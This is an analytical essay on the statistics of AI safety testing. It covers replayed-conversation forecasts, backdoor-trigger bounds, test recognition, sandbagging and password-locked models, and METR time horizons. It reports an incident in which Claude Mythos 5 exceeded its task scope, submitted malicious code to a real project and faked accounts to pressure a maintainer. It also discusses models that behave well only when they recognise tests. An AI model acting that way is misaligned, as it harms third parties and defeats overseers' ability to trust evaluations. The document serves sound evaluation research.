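Outside evaluators cannot replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. Its creators collected a million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the results with OpenAI's production rates in 19 categories.

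Although the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the predictions made from them were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in tests with WildChat at about the same rate as in real use. In the main study, which used three of the five models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and these predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

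Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which matters for judging whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, because that average covers eight categories, including these six. The two numbers must measure error differently, and a few very large errors probably explain the higher one. It is still easy to believe that predictions are worse for agentic behaviour, since about two-thirds of the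 WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting. The errors could be even larger for coding agents, because the production rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where long agentic tasks are much rarer than in Codex.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models also ranked by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This supports using public conversations to compare models, but the other companies' production rates are private, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimated rates are.

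### How wide an honest range has to be

For misbehaviour as common as that in the GPT-5.4 study, sampling error is a minor problem. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a rate of 35 in 100,000 has a 95% margin of error of about 12% of that rate in either direction. The width of the risk estimate's range depends mostly on how accurate past forecasts have been.

The errors of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 give a range for the next forecast if we assume that its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with those 20. The next error then has a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest. The largest past error was a factor of 21, so a range from the forecast divided by 21 to the forecast multiplied by 21 will contain the actual rate at least 95% of the time. The second-largest error, a factor of about 3.5, gives a 90% range. For a forecast of 10 bad replies in 100,000, the 95% range is 0.5 to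 210 and the 90% range is about 3 to 35.

The same calculation applied to the previous model's rate gives a factor of about 5 at both 90% and 95% confidence. The simulation therefore gives a narrower range at 90%, but the previous model's rate gives a narrower one at 95%. One bad forecast causes that reversal, so it is a poor reason to give up on simulation. The previous model's rate also fails badly when a behaviour is new. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a developer would not have predicted it from any record of GPT-5.

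The assumption about ranking is generous because all 20 forecasts came from the same simulation of the same release. Their errors probably share causes, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent forecasts would. A release that changes how people use the model could make every forecast worse at once. However, if the repairs to the simulation work, it may be possible to keep errors within a factor of about 2.5. A forecast of 10 in 100,000 would then mean between 4 and 25 in 100,000, but justifying a range that narrow will require further blind forecasts with published results.

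These factors apply only to the kinds of traffic in the study and to behaviour common enough to show up in it. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would produce 5,000 failures in a billion messages. To measure rarer behaviour, a developer would have to combine replayed conversations with the sampling methods for rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest this combination but have not yet tried it.

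## Models that behave differently when tested

A clean test record is least informative when a model behaves badly only under a condition that is rare in tests and common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of someone who lives where it snows all winter and buys a self-driving car that its makers hardly ever tested in snow. The condition can also be that no one is testing the model, if the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

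### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava compares a safe model with one that gives exactly the same outputs unless the input contains a trigger, which makes it misbehave. The trigger occurs with probability at most ε in a test and at least δ in real use. L is the difference the trigger makes to the average loss. If each conversation in which a model misbehaves counts as a loss of 1, and the bad model always misbehaves on the trigger while the safe one never does, L is 1 and the average loss is the misbehaviour rate.

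Testers draw m inputs at random and see only the outputs. The argument then has four steps:

1. A test can tell the two models apart only if it contains the trigger. All m tests miss the trigger with probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, and the results then look the same for both models.
2. The true risks of the two models differ by at least δL.
3. Whatever estimate the testers report lies on one side of the midpoint between the two risks. If the true risk is on the other side, the estimate is wrong by at least δL/2.
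4. If the two models are equally likely, no method can pick the wrong side less often than half of (1 − ε)^m.

Multiplying the size of the error by its probability gives the bound. For at least one of the two models,

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose that the trigger appears in one test conversation in a million and in 1% of real ones, and that L is 1. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 100,000 tests contains the trigger, so the expected error is at least 0.0025 × 0.905, or about 0.0023. Over a billion conversations, that is an error of 2.3 million failures, roughly 75 times the upper bound of 30,000 from the rule of three. Steps 3 and 4 can give a bound twice as high, 0.0045, if they use the fact that the distances from any estimate to the two true risks add up to at least δL.

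The same problem affects honest intervals. Low's formula for their minimum length implies that a 95% interval that allows for this trigger must be about 0.9 percentage points long on average, even when the model is perfectly safe.

If ε is one in a million, about three million random tests would have a 95% chance of including the trigger. But if the tests never contain it, (1 − ε)^m stays at 1 and the bound stays at 0.0025 however many tests the developer runs. This is the same problem as untested use, except that the testers don't know which conversations to add.

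### Testers who choose their inputs

A red team doesn't draw its inputs at random. Against testers who choose each input in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves only a much weaker bound:

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, the second theorem gives a bound of about 225 conversations in a billion instead of 2.3 million. Its proof has to work against every search strategy, so it places the trigger at random among all possible inputs. Anything the testers try then has the same probability ε of setting it off, but so does a real user's message, on average, so the trigger can't be much more common in use than in tests. With m tests, the bound can never exceed 1/(16m), which is 625 conversations in a billion for 100,000 tests. The rule of three already allows for 30,000, so the theorem adds nothing to ordinary sampling error.

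The large error returns only if real use contains something that testers cannot reproduce. Srivastava achieves this with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if the function turns the second part into the first. The deployer holds the key and puts a matching pair into every real input. Testers without the key can't make a matching pair, so with any realistic amount of computing power they can do little better than guess which model is safe. The proof relies on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption. It also requires that testers can't run the function forwards, because otherwise they could choose the second part, compute the first and set off the trigger.

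This describes sabotage by someone who controls both the AI system and its traffic. Most developers have more reason to worry about unplanned differences between testing and deployment. A model could respond to the date, to how long a task has been running, or to whether the files it opens look as if people have worked on them for years. None of these cues is secret, but testers may fail to reproduce them.

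Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds describe worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces them. The proofs also assume that the bad model behaves exactly like the safe one when the trigger is absent. A real model that misbehaves in use would probably leave some traces in tests, and even faint traces can become detectable over 100,000 tests. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a clean record as proof of safety, but it gives no probability that a given model is dangerous. That probability depends on whether real models can recognise tests and what they do when they recognise one.

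### How well models recognise tests

In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work, each in a fresh conversation, and asked whether they came from real use or from an evaluation. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs as evaluations in six groups of traditional tests, which included alignment tests, coding benchmarks and exam questions. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. The clues were mostly obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The false alarms in real traffic came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

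These figures show how much a clean record could lose in value. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it takes a conversation for real use. The only informative tests are then the ones it mistakes for real use. If those are a share a of n tests, and the model takes a share b of real conversations for real, the upper bound after a clean record is about

b × 3 / (a × n).

The table applies this to 100,000 clean tests of four kinds, with b at 94.6%. It uses the exact formula where few informative tests remain.

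| Kind of test | Share taken for real use | Informative tests | Upper bound per 100,000 real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | 94.88% | 94,880 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI's private question set | 1.11% | 1,110 | 255 |
| Tests for scheming | 0.01% | 10 | 24,500 |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 0% | 0 | 94,600 |

The bound in the third row is only a rough illustration because it is based on about one transcript in 10,000. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the few tests the model mistakes for real use otherwise resemble real use.

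However, the detector had an easier job than the model under test. It read the whole transcript and was asked a direct question, while the model under test had to become suspicious without being prompted. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming runs, 1.2% of the runs that tested for cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of real conversations. It may also have recognised some tests without writing that it had, so the share of scheming tests it recognised could be anywhere from about 27% to nearly 100%. If the share was 27%, 100,000 tests without misbehaviour would still put an upper bound of about 4 in 100,000 on the rate of misbehaviour, but if it was 100%, they would give no useful bound.

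Some model reasoning is also about how people will check the work. Williams and colleagues found such reasoning in 62% of the scheming runs, 76% of the cheating runs and 29% of the SWE-Bench runs, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones.

Replayed conversations avoid the obvious clues that they are tests. They may still contain subtler ones, because a detector that labels 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests could be missing a feature that separates them. A replay can also change what the model does even when it looks real, as the calculator hacking forecast suggests.

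### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

When a model recognises a test, a clean record is less informative only if the model then behaves differently. The most detailed recent evidence comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do.

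In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the task's scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

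During that run, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. If it attacked only because it believed this, the incident would be weak evidence about how it treats people it knows are real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by resuming the run in a simulator with no internet access.

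An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of space. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also included a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (exact 95% interval: 2.5% to 31%).

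In this setting, evidence that the target was real hardly affected what the model did. That is worrying, but it also suggests that misbehaviour in a simulation can predict misbehaviour outside it reasonably well.

The replays are also evidence against relying on an easier method, asking a model what would be acceptable. Six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

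### Good behaviour or a recognised test

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
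| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also far more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at spotting the test.

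Excluding runs in which a model suspects a test can greatly raise the upper bound on its attack rate. Suppose a model makes no attack in 300 runs but suspects a test in 80% of them. The upper bound is 1% if all 300 runs count, and 4.9% if only the 60 runs without suspicion count.

GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but the explanation it gave in its reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to get an account it needed. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 usually gave the same kind of explanation when they didn't attack. An attack rate of zero that depends on such obstacles may not last once a model becomes more capable or the task becomes easier. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported the higher rate for Astra from tests before its public release.

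A test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would not do otherwise. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attacked in 32% of all runs. From these two percentages alone, the attack rate in the 11% of runs where Astra did not call the results fabricated could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. More runs of the same kind would not narrow that range, but counting attacks separately in runs with and without that statement would.

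Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrongly thought that real people were simulated, and some models also say they are in a simulation during ordinary use. The recommendation seems right, and the same caution should apply to good behaviour. Testers should report how many clean runs involved a model that suspected a test, and give a second upper bound that excludes those runs.

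A developer may object that this second bound is too pessimistic, because most models that suspect a test would have behaved well anyway. The developer could make this argument precise by stating K, the largest factor by which the misbehaviour rate could rise when the model believes a situation is real. If K is 10, then observing no misbehaviour in 100,000 tests that the model recognised as tests gives an upper bound of 30 in 100,000. To estimate K, testers can hold a task fixed and vary only the evidence that it is real, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. Their results for Mythos 5 suggest a K close to 1 for that one behaviour. K is hardest to measure where it is most needed, because a model that never misbehaves in any version of the test leaves no failures to compare.

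### What access to a model's internals adds

Testers who can see inside a model may be able to check whether a trigger is active without waiting for the model to misbehave. Srivastava analyses this with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger is present in a given conversation. Let α₁ be the share of conversations with the trigger that the probe flags, and α₀ the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The quality of the probe is

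γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Testers can estimate how common the trigger is from the share of real conversations that the probe flags, using the same correction as for an imperfect grader.

Srivastava also gives a number of samples that should be enough to estimate the risk to within an error e, with a probability η of missing by more:

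m ≥ (18 / (γ²e²)) × ln(12/η).

The testers need m conversations from real use and another m from tests. With a good probe (γ = 0.9), 95% confidence and an error of 0.1 percentage points, m is about 122 million. With γ = 0.5, it is 395 million. In our example, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 100,000. To get the error down to that level, the testers would need 135 billion real conversations even with the good probe, which is 135 times as many as in the whole release.

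Part of the formula's derivation is wrong, so the formula should be treated with caution. If a probe never raises a false alarm and catches half of the conversations that contain the trigger, the average loss in the flagged conversations is already correct, but Srivastava's correction divides it by 0.5, which doubles it. The derivation also counts every test conversation as evidence about losses under the trigger, although hardly any of them contain the trigger.

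The testers can still estimate how common the trigger is, and that is enough for an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves. They can assume that the model always misbehaves on the trigger, and add the trigger's frequency to the bound of 3 in 100,000 for all other conversations. By the inequality that Srivastava uses, estimating that frequency to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 2.3 million real conversations with the good probe. The testers cannot measure the frequency of very rare triggers unless they know the probe's false alarm rate extremely well, because false alarms can hide rare triggers just as a grader's false alarms can hide rare failures.

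A probe lets testers do without examples of misbehaviour, but even this simpler calculation needs conversations from real use, which don't exist before release. Testers can substitute replayed conversations, but Srivastava shows that this can shift the estimated risk by up to τL, where τ is the largest difference between any set of conversations' probability in the replays and its probability in real use. If the replays leave out 1% of real use, the error can again reach one percentage point.

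Testers also need to know α₁, and measuring it requires examples of the trigger, which they don't have. They could plant a trigger in a copy of the model and see whether the probe finds it, but they would then have to assume that the probe works equally well on a trigger that arose by accident in training. Srivastava notes that practical methods for detecting planted triggers rely on some regularity, such as similar internal activity for all inputs that contain the trigger, and that a worst-case trigger may have no such regularity. Access to the weights does weaken the cryptographic example, because the model has to contain the function to check for matching pairs, and testers who managed to extract it could make matching pairs themselves.

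A model's written reasoning is a crude substitute for a probe, and the OpenAI figures indicate how well it works. If we assume that GPT-5.2 recognised as tests exactly the runs the detector labelled as tests, reading its reasoning caught about 27% of recognised scheming tests, with almost no false alarms in real traffic, so γ is about 0.27. For the cheating tests, γ is only about 0.012. The number of samples needed grows with 1/γ², so a probe with that γ would need more than 5,000 times as many conversations as one with a γ of 0.9. Both estimates of γ may be too low, because GPT-5.2 probably didn't recognise every test that the detector did.

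AISI found a similar gap with Mythos 5, which mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing in 45% of its answers, though the question may have prompted some of them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the model's written reasoning, but they warn that this reasoning is hard to verify because it comes from the model under investigation.

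Testers with access to a model's internals could also investigate this more directly. They could try to find and remove the pattern of internal activity that represents being tested, as Angell and colleagues partly did for refusal, and then rerun the tests. If the model started to misbehave, that would be strong evidence that its earlier good behaviour depended on recognising the test. If it still behaved well, its clean record would be better evidence of how it behaves outside tests, provided that the edit had stopped it from recognising tests and had not changed its behaviour in other ways.

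## Why capability tests give lower bounds

A capability test can underestimate what a model can do, even if the model doesn't deliberately underperform. The testers may not have found the prompt, tool or extra training that would bring out an ability, and someone else may find it later. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what others could get it to do.

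The gap follows from the definition of capability. Let M be all the methods that people might use to get a model to do a task, T the methods that the testers tried, and s(m) the model's success rate with method m. Capability is the highest success rate that any method achieves, so

highest s(m) over T ≤ highest s(m) over M = capability.

The testers measure the left-hand side. This measurement can't exceed the model's capability, because every method in T is also in M, but it may be far below that capability. If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, it is able to write one, but if it fails, the testers have learned only that the methods they tried didn't produce one.

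If a model fails all 300 attempts with one method, the rule of three puts its success rate with that method at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. Its success rate with another method could still be as high as 100%. If the model succeeds once in 300 attempts, its capability is at least 0.017% with 95% confidence, whatever other methods exist. More attempts with the same method would narrow the range for that method, but they would not reduce the elicitation gap, which is part of the unidentified uncertainty.

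The lower bound holds only if the successes are real, and a model can pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of solving it. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it looks for this. It uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before it publishes a result.

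### How large the gap has been

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to get more out of a trained model, including prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line or internet access, picking the best of several answers, agent software that lets the model revise its work, and groups of copies that criticise each other. AISI cites research that found gains comparable to using five to 20 times as much computing power in training. Simple faults that a determined user would fix can also lower a model's score, such as giving up early, lacking a tool that the task needs or putting the answer in the wrong format.

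Three published comparisons show how much a score can depend on the testers.

| Test | What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 instead of Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | The model got several attempts instead of one | 0.15 | 0.72 | 4.8 |
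| One of Meta's sets of cyber tests | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation | 5% | 100% | 20 |

In the first case, Anthropic also tested the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24. Changing the model therefore added 0.03 to the score, while changing the testers added 0.30. In the third case, Meta cited its model's low scores as evidence that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. This turned out to be true, but the scores could not support that conclusion.

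The second case shows how much extra attempts can add. A model that succeeds in 15% of single attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. An attacker benefits only if they can tell which attempt worked. That is easy for a cyberattack, which either gains access or doesn't, but much harder for a laboratory protocol.

Repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent, which limits how much they help. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would solve the two-thirds of tasks where it succeeded at least once, and it might solve some of the others too. METR runs each task only six times, and a model that solves a task one time in ten will fail all six runs 53% of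 the time.

### Arguing for an upper bound

Even if Barnett and Thiergart are right that present methods cannot set an upper bound on capability, testers may still be able to defend a narrower claim. To bound the risk of one particular release, they don't have to match every method in M. If A is the set of methods that will come into play in that release, they need only

highest s(m) over T ≥ highest s(m) over A.

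Testers can argue for this by substitution, which means testing with a person or model at least as dangerous as the one they are worried about.

In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. Suppose the concern is terrorists working alone, and the red team has 100 full-time contractors. The team outnumbers these terrorists, its members are probably more skilled, and it can read the same published research on prompting and fine-tuning. If it can't get the model to do something dangerous, a lone terrorist probably can't either. This argument depends on the two groups' labour and skill, which outsiders can check more easily than a claim about the model's hidden limits.

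Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that, even if no one tries to misuse the model, inputs in real use might trigger dangerous behaviour that the test inputs did not. The developer therefore tests a version of the model that should be at least as dangerous as the original, such as a copy trained to do the dangerous task as well as it can.

Testers usually can't measure the risk itself, such as the number of back doors a model would insert into a company's code each month. They instead give the model a similar or easier task, get the best performance they can from it, and extrapolate to the real risk. The bound also depends on how well the test task represents the real one.

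These arguments also assume that the release does not change after testing. A red team that matches lone attackers today may fall behind them when someone publishes a better method. The developer then has to forecast such improvements or repeat the tests as methods change.

For the second kind of elicitation, the developer can start with a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. The developer lists the reasons a model might underperform, such as reluctance to do harm or a habit of imitating mediocre human answers, and argues that the training has removed them. This argument works for causes of underperformance that affect many tasks. For example, if the helpful-only training includes some dangerous tasks, a general reluctance to cause harm would also appear there, and the training would reduce it. The argument is much weaker for a model that sandbags (deliberately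 underperforms) only on the few tests that matter most.

### Finding abilities that a model hides

Three kinds of evidence can make it less likely that a model is sandbagging. The first is that the model can't come up with a strategy for sandbagging, though this is hard to argue for models that recognise tests as well as GPT-5.2 did. The second is that its scores follow the trend set by smaller or earlier models. The third is that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, since the reverse would be suspicious.

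If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its scores on them may stand out. If it sandbags across a whole field, ordinary training to improve its work in that field will tend to remove the behaviour. But testers can spot an odd score only if they know roughly what to expect. Nobody knows how good a given model should be at fooling a detector that reads its internals, so a low score on that task would not look strange.

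If these arguments fail, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and see whether its performance jumps. To test this method, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contains a password and like a weak one when it doesn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the training examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to give strong answers only when it saw the correct one.

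The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough, and fine-tuning on one kind of task could also unlock others. When they had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards the better answers, often worked too, but less reliably. These results are encouraging for abilities that people can demonstrate, but less so for abilities that exceed the testers' own, because good demonstrations may not exist.

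Results like these don't give a bound for a real model. Even if a method recovered the hidden ability in 20 out of 20 locked models, it could fail on up to 14% of further models of the same kind. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might also hide its abilities differently from one that researchers locked on purpose. And researchers can check only whether a method recovers performance they had already seen, so these experiments don't test whether it would reveal an ability nobody has observed.

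Fine-tuning can also miss sandbagging confined to a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the training leaves it out. If it sandbags on three, the chance that the training leaves out all three falls to 8%. The developer could train on every task, but a model that then succeeds may have learned the skill during the training. This matters a great deal if attackers can only send the model prompts, but little if they can fine-tune it, since they could then teach it the same skill.

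Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can reward only what the model tries, and a model could avoid its best strategies during training. Testers can suggest strategies and check that the model carries them out properly, but they may not think of the best ones. In RE-Bench, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training a model to copy human experts could make it look less capable than it is.

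### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are an example of a capability measure published with a range. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, so METR used an expert's figure for them.

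METR (2026) gives the formula that it fits to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

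METR calculates a 95% interval by resampling its data many times. Each time, it randomly draws groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. The intervals in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
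|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 21 hours. It narrowed when METR increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That part of the uncertainty was sampling error, so more tasks reduced it. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and passed so many of the tasks that the interval widened again.

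### When a model passes most of the tasks

When a model passes nearly every task, a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in time horizon. As a simplified example, suppose testers have 40 independent tasks that each take a human 16 hours, and they know that β is 0.6. If a model passes 20 of them, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is 34% to 66%, which puts its time horizon between 5 and 49 hours. If it passes 38, the interval for its success rate is narrower, at 83% to 99.4%, but its time horizon could be anywhere from 230 to 78,000 hours (about 39 years of full-time work). If it passes all 40, the data put no upper limit on its time horizon.

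The only remedy is longer tasks, and those are expensive to make and to time. None of METR's tasks takes more than 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 longest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

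Other tests have hit the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra passed nearly everything, so the estimate of its time horizon is a range from eight minutes to one hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that models would exceed seven minutes by 2028.

### What METR's intervals leave out

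METR's intervals show how much the estimates would vary with other tasks of the same kind, but they leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve and the human times. METR tried other curves for Opus 4.6, and reasonable choices changed the 50% time horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Under the standard curve, a capable model almost never fails a very short task. If it fails a few, the fitted curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

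A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop reflects how much noise a small number of tasks can introduce. Both figures lie within the published interval.

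The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors in many tasks partly cancel out. But if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the errors would not cancel, and every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double is more reliable, and it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

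Nguyen and Fithian question whether the time a task takes people is an even measure of its difficulty for models. In their analysis of 26 models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety margin stated as a multiple of the time horizon would cover only a small difference in capability in the first range and a much larger one in the second.

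None of these ranges includes the elicitation gap. METR chooses the agent software using a small set of practice tasks, fixes obvious faults, and then runs the main test once with it. The 66-hour upper end for Opus 4.6 therefore describes what the model might achieve on other tasks with METR's set-up, and someone with a better set-up could exceed it.

METR moved all its tests from one software platform to another, which gives some evidence of how much its own choices matter. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 after the move, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, the three models compared scored almost the same on both platforms. These differences are much smaller than those in the table of elicitation gaps. A competent team seems to get similar results from two reasonable set-ups, but this doesn't show how much an untried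 third one might add.

A test success is a firm lower bound only for tasks like those in the test, because success on a tidy task doesn't prove that a model can do similar work in an untidy setting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report from work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on another capability index, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the direction of the gap fits METR's own finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

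### Safety margins

Since testers can't measure the elicitation gap, developers can allow for it with a safety margin. If a success rate of D would be dangerous, and others might achieve up to g times the testers' success rate, the developer should apply safeguards when the measured rate reaches D/g. For example, if a 50% success rate would be dangerous, the ratios in the table of elicitation gaps give thresholds of 21%, 10% and 2.5%. The lowest threshold would also trigger safeguards for many harmless models.

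When the model never succeeds, the developer has to apply the factor to the upper bound, because any multiple of zero is still zero. After 300 failures, the 1% upper bound becomes 20% if g is 20. To keep the bound at 1% after applying the factor, the testers need about 6,000 attempts without a success. This margin covers only methods that multiply a small success rate. If a model fails because it lacks a tool the task requires, its success rate may be exactly zero without the tool and high with it, and testers could not detect this by running more attempts without the tool.

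Choosing g is harder. The ranking argument that gave a range for OpenAI's forecasts gives only 75% confidence in a margin of 20, based on the cases in the table. The developer would need 19 comparable cases for 95% confidence. The cases in the table aren't very comparable, and people probably noticed and discussed them because the differences were large. A margin based on them could therefore be too wide for a careful team. It could also be too narrow, because there may be larger gaps where no second team has looked.

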